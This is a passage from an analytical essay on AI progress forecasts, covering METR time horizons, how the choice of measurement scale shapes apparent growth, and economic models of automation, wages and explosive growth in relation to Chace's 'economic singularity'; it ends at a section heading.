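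The same curves give a much less favourable result at 80 per cent, putting that horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both values are very uncertain because they are far below the task lengths in the table, but they are consistent with a criticism by the writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. He thinks automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, so benchmarks leave out many of the messy parts of real work.

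OpenAI's agents also performed very unevenly across kinds of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When success depends so much on the kind of work, it falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent horizon can lengthen with very little improvement in the 80 per cent horizon. Neither series follows a fixed set of tasks, so the figures will understate progress if researchers give harder work to better agents.

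METR's November tests included two kinds of work that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. However, the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations to "borderline above" it. These ratings have too few levels to show whether progress is exponential, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

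These results matter more to Chace's argument than the longest horizon does. Employers can already hand a growing amount of checkable work to AI, but his economic singularity requires machines to do the rest as well. He thinks most remaining jobs are safe only while AI lacks common sense, so a rapid rise in horizons on judgement-heavy work in several fields at once would suggest that this protection was ending.

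### From two working days to a working year

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the point where the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. The dates depend on the doubling time and on which horizon one starts from:

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
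|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50%: 16 hours in March 2026 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| METR's tasks at 80%: about 3.2 hours in March 2026 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks at 50%: about 2.2 hours in October 2026 | January 2030 | mid-2032 |

Even the slowest combination takes at most six years. If growth is exponential, a large error in the starting point makes only a modest difference. If the horizon is really ten times shorter, reaching the same point takes about 13 months longer at the faster pace and 23 months longer at the slower one.

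The dates in such forecasts have moved earlier. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach that length by early 2028 even if it doubled only every seven months.

A different growth curve would change the dates far more than the choice among these starting points. Under Ge and colleagues' second model, the horizon would level off long before it reached a working month unless another breakthrough arrived. Growth in training compute will also probably slow before 2030, within the period most of these forecasts cover. *The Customer Is the Builder* therefore presents its dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

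Confirming that a model had reached 2,000 hours would also be very hard. Three successful human attempts at one such task would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the human work in METR's 2025 study. The task would need a goal that stayed fixed for a year and a result that a computer could score, and it could not be a bundle of smaller jobs. Few people have a year of work like that, because they change their plans as they learn more, respond to colleagues and customers, and often have to decide what to do next.

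O'Neill and colleagues treat task length as a direct measure of capability. They extend the seven-month trend and conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length. If so, a task 5,000 times as long does not necessarily require 5,000 times the ability.

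## How the choice of scale decides whether growth looks exponential

METR's chart can show exponential growth because hours of work have a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. Intelligence has no agreed unit or zero. Researchers can usually tell which of two systems is better, but not whether it is 10 per cent or ten times better, so they can't say that capability grows by a constant percentage. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how researchers measure AI, compares the problem to measuring temperature in Celsius. Going from 1°C to 2°C doesn't make anything twice as hot, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention.

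### Three curves from the same chess games

The shape of progress in chess depends on the unit, even though chess has an unusually well-established scale of skill. If one player's Elo rating is d points above another's, the stronger player should score 10^(d/400) game points for every one lost, counting a draw as half a point for each player. A player with a 100-point rating lead should therefore score 64 per cent of the game points.

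Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reports in CITP Blog's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year. A program that started level with a fixed opponent and improved at that rate would get these results:

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning a point | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
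| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo rating rises in a straight line, the odds double every 2.4 years, and the share of points levels off. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Thompson and colleagues found linear progress in chess because they used Elo, but they could have reported exponential progress in the odds from the same games.

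Felten had used the straight line to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote on CITP Blog that computing power had doubled about every 18 months and algorithms had improved at a similar rate, but chess ratings had risen only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's ability to design its successor rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Then dI/dt is proportional to log I, and intelligence after t years is roughly proportional to t log t, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

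When readers objected that he could have plotted the odds instead, Felten agreed that the two scales give identical predictions. He still considered Elo the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. But the officials wanted a convenient way to rank people, and classes of equal width don't show that each 200 points represents the same amount of skill.

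Felten's conclusion holds up better than his choice of scale. If the odds double every 2.4 years and computing power doubles every 1.5 years, the odds grow as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, or a lower power if better algorithms account for some of the gain. With r = 0.6, the growth equation gives slower-than-exponential growth, so there is still no explosion. The weak point is the assumption that designing machines is like chess. He found this plausible based on complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, but admitted that no one could be sure.

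Changing the scale from ratings to odds can't remove the ceiling on progress either. Perfect play sets a maximum rating, which one estimate put at about 3,600 when the best programs were rated 3,400 to 3,500.

### What a point on Epoch AI's index means

Most tests of AI last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many such tests into one scale that can cover a longer period. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

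score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a table of results, which in one edition covered 147 models and 39 tests. Models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one show how far apart the two are.

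Only differences between C and D matter in the formula, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Percentage growth in the index is therefore meaningless, but one can compare how many points models gain in different years.

On any one test, each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, much as 100 extra Elo points multiply the odds of winning by 1.8. But the factor differs between tests, while in chess it is the same against every opponent.

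### Why percentage scores mislead

A score that doubles every year from 1 per cent reaches 64 per cent after six years and has no room to double again. Percentage scores therefore can't show lasting exponential growth, however fast the systems improve. Epoch AI's data, which here run to August 2025, show how three mathematics tests cover different parts of the index:

| Model | Index | GSM8K (school word problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (advanced problems) |
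|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | | |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini, the index rose by 10.5 points and the score on competition problems rose by 70 percentage points. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the index rose by almost as much, but the score rose by only 10 percentage points. Judged by that test alone, progress would have seemed extremely fast and then leveled off, but neither pattern is good evidence about the pace of AI as a whole.

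Felten replied to another critic that some tasks do have an obvious measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. But even an error rate can be plotted in more than one way. If errors fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, accuracy rises more and more slowly, from 90 to 95 to 97.5 per cent, while the average number of images per mistake doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. If the error rate reaches zero, the number of images per mistake becomes infinite, while accuracy reaches only 100 per cent.

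Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from the choice of measure. He warns that METR's time horizon could behave the same way. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system did the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### Four index points for each doubling

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the index rose by about 24 points, while METR's time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, about 61-fold. That is just under six doublings, or roughly four index points per doubling. The conversion also works reasonably well for models outside that pair:

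- o3 scored 144.3 on the index, which converts to a horizon of about 80 minutes. METR measured 92 minutes on its original tasks.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, which converts to an index of about 157. Adding six months of growth at 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives almost the same number, though this compares the model with the trend and not with its own index score.

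When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. Either way, steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the CITP Blog, Felten suggests that a quantity is growing exponentially if people naturally describe its growth by a percentage or a doubling time. By that rule, AI progress is exponential when reported as METR's time horizon and linear when reported as a score on Epoch AI's index.

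The essay on measurement suggests that the two scales are related in this way because people's completion times tend to rise exponentially with the difficulty of a task. A steady improvement in ability would then let AI complete exponentially longer tasks. In METR's data, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 per cent of the tasks completed. The exponential curve may therefore reflect how long people take over hard problems more than how fast AI improves.

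The essay also points out that if the time horizon is capability itself, a single update added more than all previous progress in AI combined, which seems odd. On the figures it uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the same is true of any quantity that more than doubles in one step, and no one finds it absurd when a company's revenue does so. The example shows only that hours don't match the everyday idea of intelligence, not that they are the wrong unit.

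Progress has not kept a constant pace on either scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The time horizon also began to grow faster around then, which seems to confirm the finding.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that both measures may share a flaw. Many of the tests added to Epoch AI's index since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the new reasoning models are strong, and they separate good models from slightly better ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Steady progress could then look faster once models reached the newer or longer tasks. The essay calls its evidence far from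 conclusive, because the data would look the same if the tests had become sharper and Epoch AI's method had properly corrected for it. Still, the two measures confirm each other less than they would if they used unrelated kinds of task.

### What a change of scale leaves unchanged

Suppose a chess program has a rating of 2,000 and gains 50 points a year, while the human champion stays at 2,850. The program catches up in 17 years. Measured by its odds of beating the champion, the program must improve 133-fold and does so at 33 per cent a year, which also takes 17 years. Any scale that ranks the systems in the same order gives the same date for overtaking.

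Extrapolation is more sensitive to the choice of scale. A forecaster who measured the program's strength by the odds and extended the first year's gain of 33 per cent as a straight line would expect to wait almost 400 years. Forecasters have to find a scale on which past progress was regular and then check that it stays regular.

Chace's economic singularity and Kurzweil's human-level AI both depend on machines overtaking people, so the choice of scale doesn't affect whether or when they happen. Forecasting the date from computing power is harder, because Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between.

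Estimates of feedback, r, depend on the scale used to measure capability. If capability A grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of A grows linearly, so its r is 0. Ord shows that a mathematical singularity survives the switch to a logarithm, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. The singularity might not survive a switch to a measure that has a ceiling or covers more kinds of ability. AI could become far more efficient at tasks that a computer can score and still be no better at work that requires judgement. The estimates of r by Tadepalli and others therefore apply to the efficiency or task coverage they measured, and don't establish how quickly intelligence in general would grow.

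The choice of scale affects Hanson's argument least, because his growth modes concern population and output, which have true zeros. Sceptics can't use linear Elo gains to show that intelligence grows slowly, or a score levelling off near 100 per cent to show that Modis is right about an S-curve. But they can still argue that discoveries may become so hard that progress stops below the human level, because progress that stops would do so on every scale.

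### Hours and money

Hours of human work and money are better units for testing Chace's claim because both have a true zero and employers already use them. No one knows what 300 points on Epoch AI's index would mean for an employer.

Measuring capability in hours still leaves out a great deal, since a system that completes eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work. The essay reports that METR's time horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers found productivity effects ranging from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain, with many caveats about the gain.

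Measuring capability in money comes closer to what people care about, but what customers pay also depends on competition, fashion and how quickly firms reorganise their work. The best footballers earn many times as much as ordinary professionals, though they don't run many times as fast, because a small advantage can win most of the prizes. A slightly better AI model might earn most of the revenue in its market. But if competition makes a useful service nearly free, its revenue can fall while its abilities improve. Comparisons between a machine and a worker also depend on the wage, which can rise or fall as machines take over more of the work.

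## Whether machines cheaper than workers would break economic rules

Chace says that the normal rules will break down once machines do every paid task more cheaply than people. Four economic rules are at stake, all of which have held fairly well in rich countries for a century or more:

1. Output per person grows by a few per cent a year, at a steady rate.
2. Workers receive a roughly constant share of all income, about two thirds.
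3. Wages rise with productivity.
4. People who lose their jobs to machines find others, so nearly everyone who wants work has it.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor identified the first two in 1957. The third largely follows from them, because if workers' share of income stays constant, their pay must grow as fast as their output. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that full automation would break the first two rules under almost any standard assumptions. They find the effect on wages much harder to predict.

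### How full automation changes growth and wages

Machines and workers currently complement each other. A haulage firm that doubles its fleet without hiring drivers gains very little. Saving and investment can add machines but not workers, so labour is scarcer and limits output. Growth then depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, and that technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year.

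If machines could do everything that people do, output would be

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B how much each produces. Machines could now build more machines without waiting for people, so output would grow exponentially even if A never improved. If A rose as well, growth would be super-exponential. Workers' share of income, BL / (AK + BL), would fall towards zero in either case.

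Workers can still earn a good wage when their share of output is small, if output is large enough. If workers receive 60 per cent of an output of 100, they get 60. If output grows twentyfold while their share falls to 3 per cent, they still get 60. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once investors have supplied enough equipment for everyone. Immigrants with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, though some of those workers may earn less.

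Two things could push wages down. Very productive robots might draw investment away from the tools and buildings that make people productive. And if robots and people both depend on land or minerals, whose supply is fixed, more robots leave less for each worker.

The same review qualifies Chace's example of the horses. Horses now do a far smaller share of the work, but people still spend money on them for other reasons. Trammell and Korinek think people might similarly keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services.

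Economists' models differ most from Chace's account on the fourth rule. Chace's *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions* (2026) argues that human labour will become uncompetitive, leaving no jobs for people unless someone subsidises them. In the standard models no one is unemployed, because wages fall until employers want to hire everyone. If a machine does an hour's work for 50 cents, an employer will pay a person up to 50 cents for the same work. Few people could live on that, and a minimum wage would cause unemployment instead. So Chace's singularity could first appear as a collapse in wages.

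### Why exponential progress can mean steady automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as a very large number of small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises as computing advances. They use the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for AI that can do every task people can.

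Suppose a person charges $20 for any task, while a machine today would cost between $20 and $20 million, depending on the task's difficulty. Suppose also that a sixth of all tasks fall within each of the six factors of ten in that range, and that machine costs fall tenfold a year. After one year, machines are cheaper than people at every task for which a machine initially cost up to $200, a sixth of the total. After two years, the limit is $2,000 and the share is a third. After six years, machines are cheaper at every task.

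Hanson objects that exponential progress is compatible with a constant rate of job loss. In one example, machine costs fall fourfold a year and machines take over about a tenth of the tasks each year, reaching all of them in ten years.

The result depends on how the tasks are distributed by cost. If half of them lay within a factor of ten, machines would take over half of all work in one year. If each tenfold fall in cost automated only a tenth of the remaining tasks, machines would never take over all of them. Korinek and Suh think there may be an upper limit to the difficulty of human work because the brain's computing capacity is finite. But society might reserve some tasks for people, such as those of priests and judges, even if machines could do them.

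Economists often reply that technology creates new tasks as well as automating old ones. Korinek and Suh answer that a new job mostly recombines old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, typing, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. Once machines have those abilities, they can do the new job too. This supports Chace's claim that new jobs need not go to people, although companies might take years to automate a new combination of abilities.

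### When wages hold and when they fall early

Now let displaced workers move freely to the tasks that machines can't yet do. In Korinek and Suh's model, the result depends on how many machines there are. On the value they use in their simulations for how easily one task can replace another, and with simple units, output is

Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L],

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Applying the formula to the six-year example, with the wage before any automation set at 1, gives:

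| Year | Tasks automated | Wage with unlimited machines | Wage with four machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 67% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 36 | 1 |
| 6 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the supply of machines is unlimited, the result is Chace's avalanche. Workers move into the shrinking set of tasks still done by humans, which become more valuable because output depends on them. Wages rise until machines take over the last tasks, then drop by 97 per cent within a year.

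With a fixed number of machines, wages peak soon after the third year. As machines take on more tasks, there are fewer machines for each one, and workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once machines can do four fifths of the tasks, more than a year before full automation, people are no longer scarcer than machines and earn only what a machine would.

A real economy would be somewhere in between, since people would invest in more machines as the returns rose. Korinek and Suh add this investment in four simulations:

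| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

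The baseline simulation spreads the tasks evenly, as in the six-year example, but wages still fall before the end. Chace's version requires machines to multiply faster than they do in that simulation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a 2024 summary of the scenarios, adds that wages may fall even if machines never take over everything.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if some work always remains for people, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages rise fastest at 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, automation outpaces investment and wages eventually collapse. These thresholds are only illustrative, because they assume that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year under full automation.

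Limited natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that scarce materials receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Trammell and Korinek think resources are unlikely to stop growth in the foreseeable future, because they receive less than 5 per cent of income and that share is not clearly rising. But the two economists consider it optimistic to expect no drag on growth. In their model with a fixed resource, wages eventually stagnate once machines can fully replace workers, even if technology raises the productivity of both equally.

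All these examples assume that people can change jobs. If displaced drivers can't become nurses, nurses' wages may rise while drivers' wages fall to the cost of a machine. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most people's labour loses its value. The average wage would then stay high long after most workers' wages had fallen.

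### The dispute over explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated how much faster the economy would grow if machines replaced workers. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, lasting at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

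Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line on which every task is essential. If machines do half the tasks instantly but the displaced workers can't help with the rest, the line moves no faster. If they can help, each remaining task gets twice as many people and the line moves twice as fast. If each year machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks and new ideas become 1 per cent harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 per cent. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators without any lasting rise in the growth rate.

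Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth probably needs either full automation or a much faster pace. But he argues that bottlenecks would have to be very large to prevent explosive growth. Even if AI could never do one quarter of all tasks, automating the other three quarters might increase output tenfold to a hundredfold.

Korinek and Suh's formula supports the lower end of that range. With unlimited machines, automating three quarters of the tasks makes output 16 times as large. If that takes ten years, output grows 32 per cent a year, but if it takes a century, growth is only 2.8 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long automation takes. Besiroglu expects a few decades at most, because companies can buy more computing power far faster than a society can train more engineers. Clancy points out that the incentive to automate has also risen for a century, without growth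 speeding up.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set a higher threshold of 30 per cent a year. They review nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for human-made goods, and find that none clearly rules out such growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Besiroglu's estimates in the debate give a similar figure. He put the chance of sufficiently capable AI this century at 80 per cent, which multiplied by his 65 per cent estimate gives 52 per cent.

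One of their calculations doesn't require technology to improve after AI matches people. If the hardware and electricity for a digital worker cost $15,000, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year. But that cost depends on AI software using computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If a digital worker needed ten times as much computing power, the same formula would require the economy to invest everything it produced. At their recent rate of improvement, AI chips would take almost six years to make up that difference.

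Faster research could add to the growth, though perhaps not by enough to keep it accelerating. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the return on research across the US economy is about one third. An explosion requires a return above 1, and chip research has had a return of about 5. Automating research might therefore produce runaway progress in computing but not in housing or health care.

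### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015) made a related point in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*: "the economy does not run on bits alone". However cheap computing becomes, people still need food, energy and buildings. If information can easily replace these and other inputs, growth speeds up. If it can't, further improvements in computing eventually make little difference to the economy.

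Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean growth of more than 20 per cent a year, not the end of paid work. In his simulation, machines improve by 10 per cent a year and replace labour fairly easily, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Almost all income goes to capital, but wages also rise, eventually by 200 per cent a year.

In a revised version, Nordhaus (2017) checked US data for six signs that such a singularity was approaching:

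| Expected sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ease of substitution close to the dividing line | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
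| Information technology forms more of the capital stock | Its share is rising slowly | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Uncounted gains raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test bears on Kurzweil's claim that official statistics miss most of the gains from computing. If computers were improving other businesses in ways the statistics missed, those businesses should produce more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus found no general increase of this kind, but the test can't detect free services that people enjoy at home.

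Nordhaus's 2021 journal version reached a similar conclusion. According to a forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, it also found that capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly and that wage growth was slowing. One reader accepted this as evidence against an early singularity but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson read the original results as rejecting four of the model's six predictions.

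The tests are good evidence that computers had not put the economy on an explosive path by the mid-2010s. They are much weaker evidence about a sudden change, because Nordhaus's model produces a gradual one with decades of warning. His third sign, a rise in capital's share of income, could even point the wrong way. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, it would also give very little notice. With ten machines per worker and tasks that are hard to replace with one another, workers still receive about 90 per cent of income when machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks, but only 9 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

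### What has happened to firms and workers so far

More American companies are using AI, but most still don't. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asked firms the same question throughout. They count firms that make any use of AI, so they don't show how much work it does. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

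The clearest sign of trouble for workers is among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In August 2026 they reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. AI may be replacing junior staff, whose work is often easy to specify and check. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom could also explain some of the gap. The team's first study, in 2025, found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, which weakens the hiring boom as an explanation.

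Programming offers some support for Clancy's assembly line. In results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. But some of the extra code may be useful inside companies that never release it.

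None of this has yet changed the national figures much. The US economy grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025, and 62.6 per cent of adults were working or looking for work. Neither figure suggests a break from the first three rules, but those rules describe long-run trends, so one year of data can't confirm that they still hold.

### What economists expect by 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected major advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5 per cent a year. Standard forecasts at the time were 2.0 per cent for the medium term and 1.7 per cent for the long term.

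*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, reports that economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, so they did not get this result by assuming that AI would stall. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

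The survey also asked about labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. HCAMag, a trade publication, took these median forecasts for 2050 from the paper:

| AI progress | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

In the rapid scenario, the 10th to 90th percentile range for participation is 45.5 to 61.0 per cent. The median is 7.6 percentage points below the 2025 level. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of this fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Participation falls by 3.4 points even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is ageing.

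With about 275 million American adults, the whole decline of 7.6 points is about 21 million people. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a thread from the institute that puts the 10 million beside the 55 per cent figure, so a reader could easily mistake the 10 million for the whole decline. The thread also gives economists' forecasts of 3.5 per cent annual growth in the rapid scenario and an 80 per cent share of wealth for the richest tenth.

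The rapid scenario comes close to the conditions for Chace's economic singularity, yet these economists expect more than half of adults to still be in the labour force twenty years later. In the survey, experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it would become. Many of them would therefore accept Chace's view of the technology but reject his account of its consequences. Their forecasts don't settle the matter, because they are informed opinions about conditions no economist has observed.

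### How to tell an avalanche from ordinary adjustment

An avalanche may not show up in employment figures beforehand, but it should show up in growth and wages if it develops task by task. In the earlier example of an economy with a hundred tasks, each of the last five has twenty times as many workers as at the start. If every task is essential and machines raise output in the other tasks to match, total output must be about twenty times as large, or more if some tasks can partly replace others. Output would double in the last year before full automation, as the number of human tasks falls from ten to five. Growth of 2.4 per cent a year is therefore evidence that no avalanche of this kind is close.

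Pay in the jobs that machines can't do would show which kind of change was happening. If it rose quickly while displaced workers moved into those jobs, the economy would be following the path with plentiful machines, and wages could later collapse. If employment stayed high but pay in those jobs fell, the wage decline would already have started. In ordinary adjustment, most displaced workers would find jobs at similar pay, and wages would keep growing at about their usual rate. The important facts about the young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data are where they go next and what they earn there.

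Employment could still collapse suddenly, without a boom, if a single advance, such as the common sense Chace expects, let machines take over most jobs at once. The best warning of this would be the cost of doing the remaining work by machine. Researchers could take a fixed sample of paid tasks, including physical work and work that requires judgement, and record each year what it would cost to have a machine do each one reliably. If the cost of most remaining tasks were within a factor of two or three of the human wage, a sudden collapse would be plausible. If machines were nearly competitive at office work but a thousand times too expensive at plumbing, plumbers would have about five years to prepare even if the cost fell fourfold every year.

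## Which singularity would come first, and when

The order of the two singularities depends largely on whether machines take over AI research before or after most other jobs. Chace expects the economic singularity first because "there is more to life than jobs". A machine could put people out of work without matching everything else the human mind can do, whereas a superintelligence would have to surpass nearly all of it. In 2015 he expected a long gap between the two singularities, but by 2025 he had shortened it to a few years.

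The argument is strongest under the loose definition of the economic singularity, which allows a minority of people to still have jobs. That could happen if machines took over driving, accounting and nursing while AI researchers and a few million others with harder jobs stayed employed.

With the strict definition, a long gap between the economic singularity and superintelligence is much less likely. Designing AI systems is a paid task, so machines that do every paid task better than people would also design AI better. Good's feedback could therefore begin by the economic singularity at the latest. The gap could last decades only if the feedback were very weak, with ideas getting harder to find about as fast as the machines got better at finding them.

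### Why AI research might go first

AI companies can automate their own research without robots or outside customers, and a computer can check many of the results. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Machines might then surpass people inside a few laboratories while most of the economy still employed human workers.

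Cost also favours this order, because a laboratory will pay far more for machine labour than most employers will. According to OpenAI, by August 2026 the heaviest tenth of users in its research organisation were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $875 an hour over an eight-hour day. Suppose the first superhuman system cost $1,000 an hour to run. If the cost fell fourfold a year, the conservative rate that Genewein and colleagues use, it would take almost three years to reach $20 an hour. The technological singularity could begin during those years, while a clerk was still cheaper than the machine.

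Automating AI research might not produce a machine that surpasses people in general ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow abilities are enough to sustain the feedback. The economists therefore think acceleration is likely to appear first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields progress slowly. Machines might then be far better than people at optimising code and still be unable to run a school. That would be neither singularity, though progress in narrow abilities could spill over into broad ones.

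### How the two might merge

A single advance could cause both singularities. Chace expects a model with common sense to take over most remaining jobs within months, and the same model would presumably be a much better AI researcher. Alternatively, superintelligence might arrive first and quickly design the cheap robots needed for the last physical jobs.

A third route requires no further advance in ability. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people. One machine that could do any single person's job would not meet that description, but thousands working together might. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a company that can run one such machine could run a thousand three years later. Chace's gap of a few years is about that long. Whether the machines would amount to a superintelligence depends on how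 well they could divide up the work, which is Trammell's question about coordination.

Genewein and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across science and technology is a better description than one great step. In that case, the order of the two singularities would matter less, because neither would have a clear date.

### How much AI research AI already does

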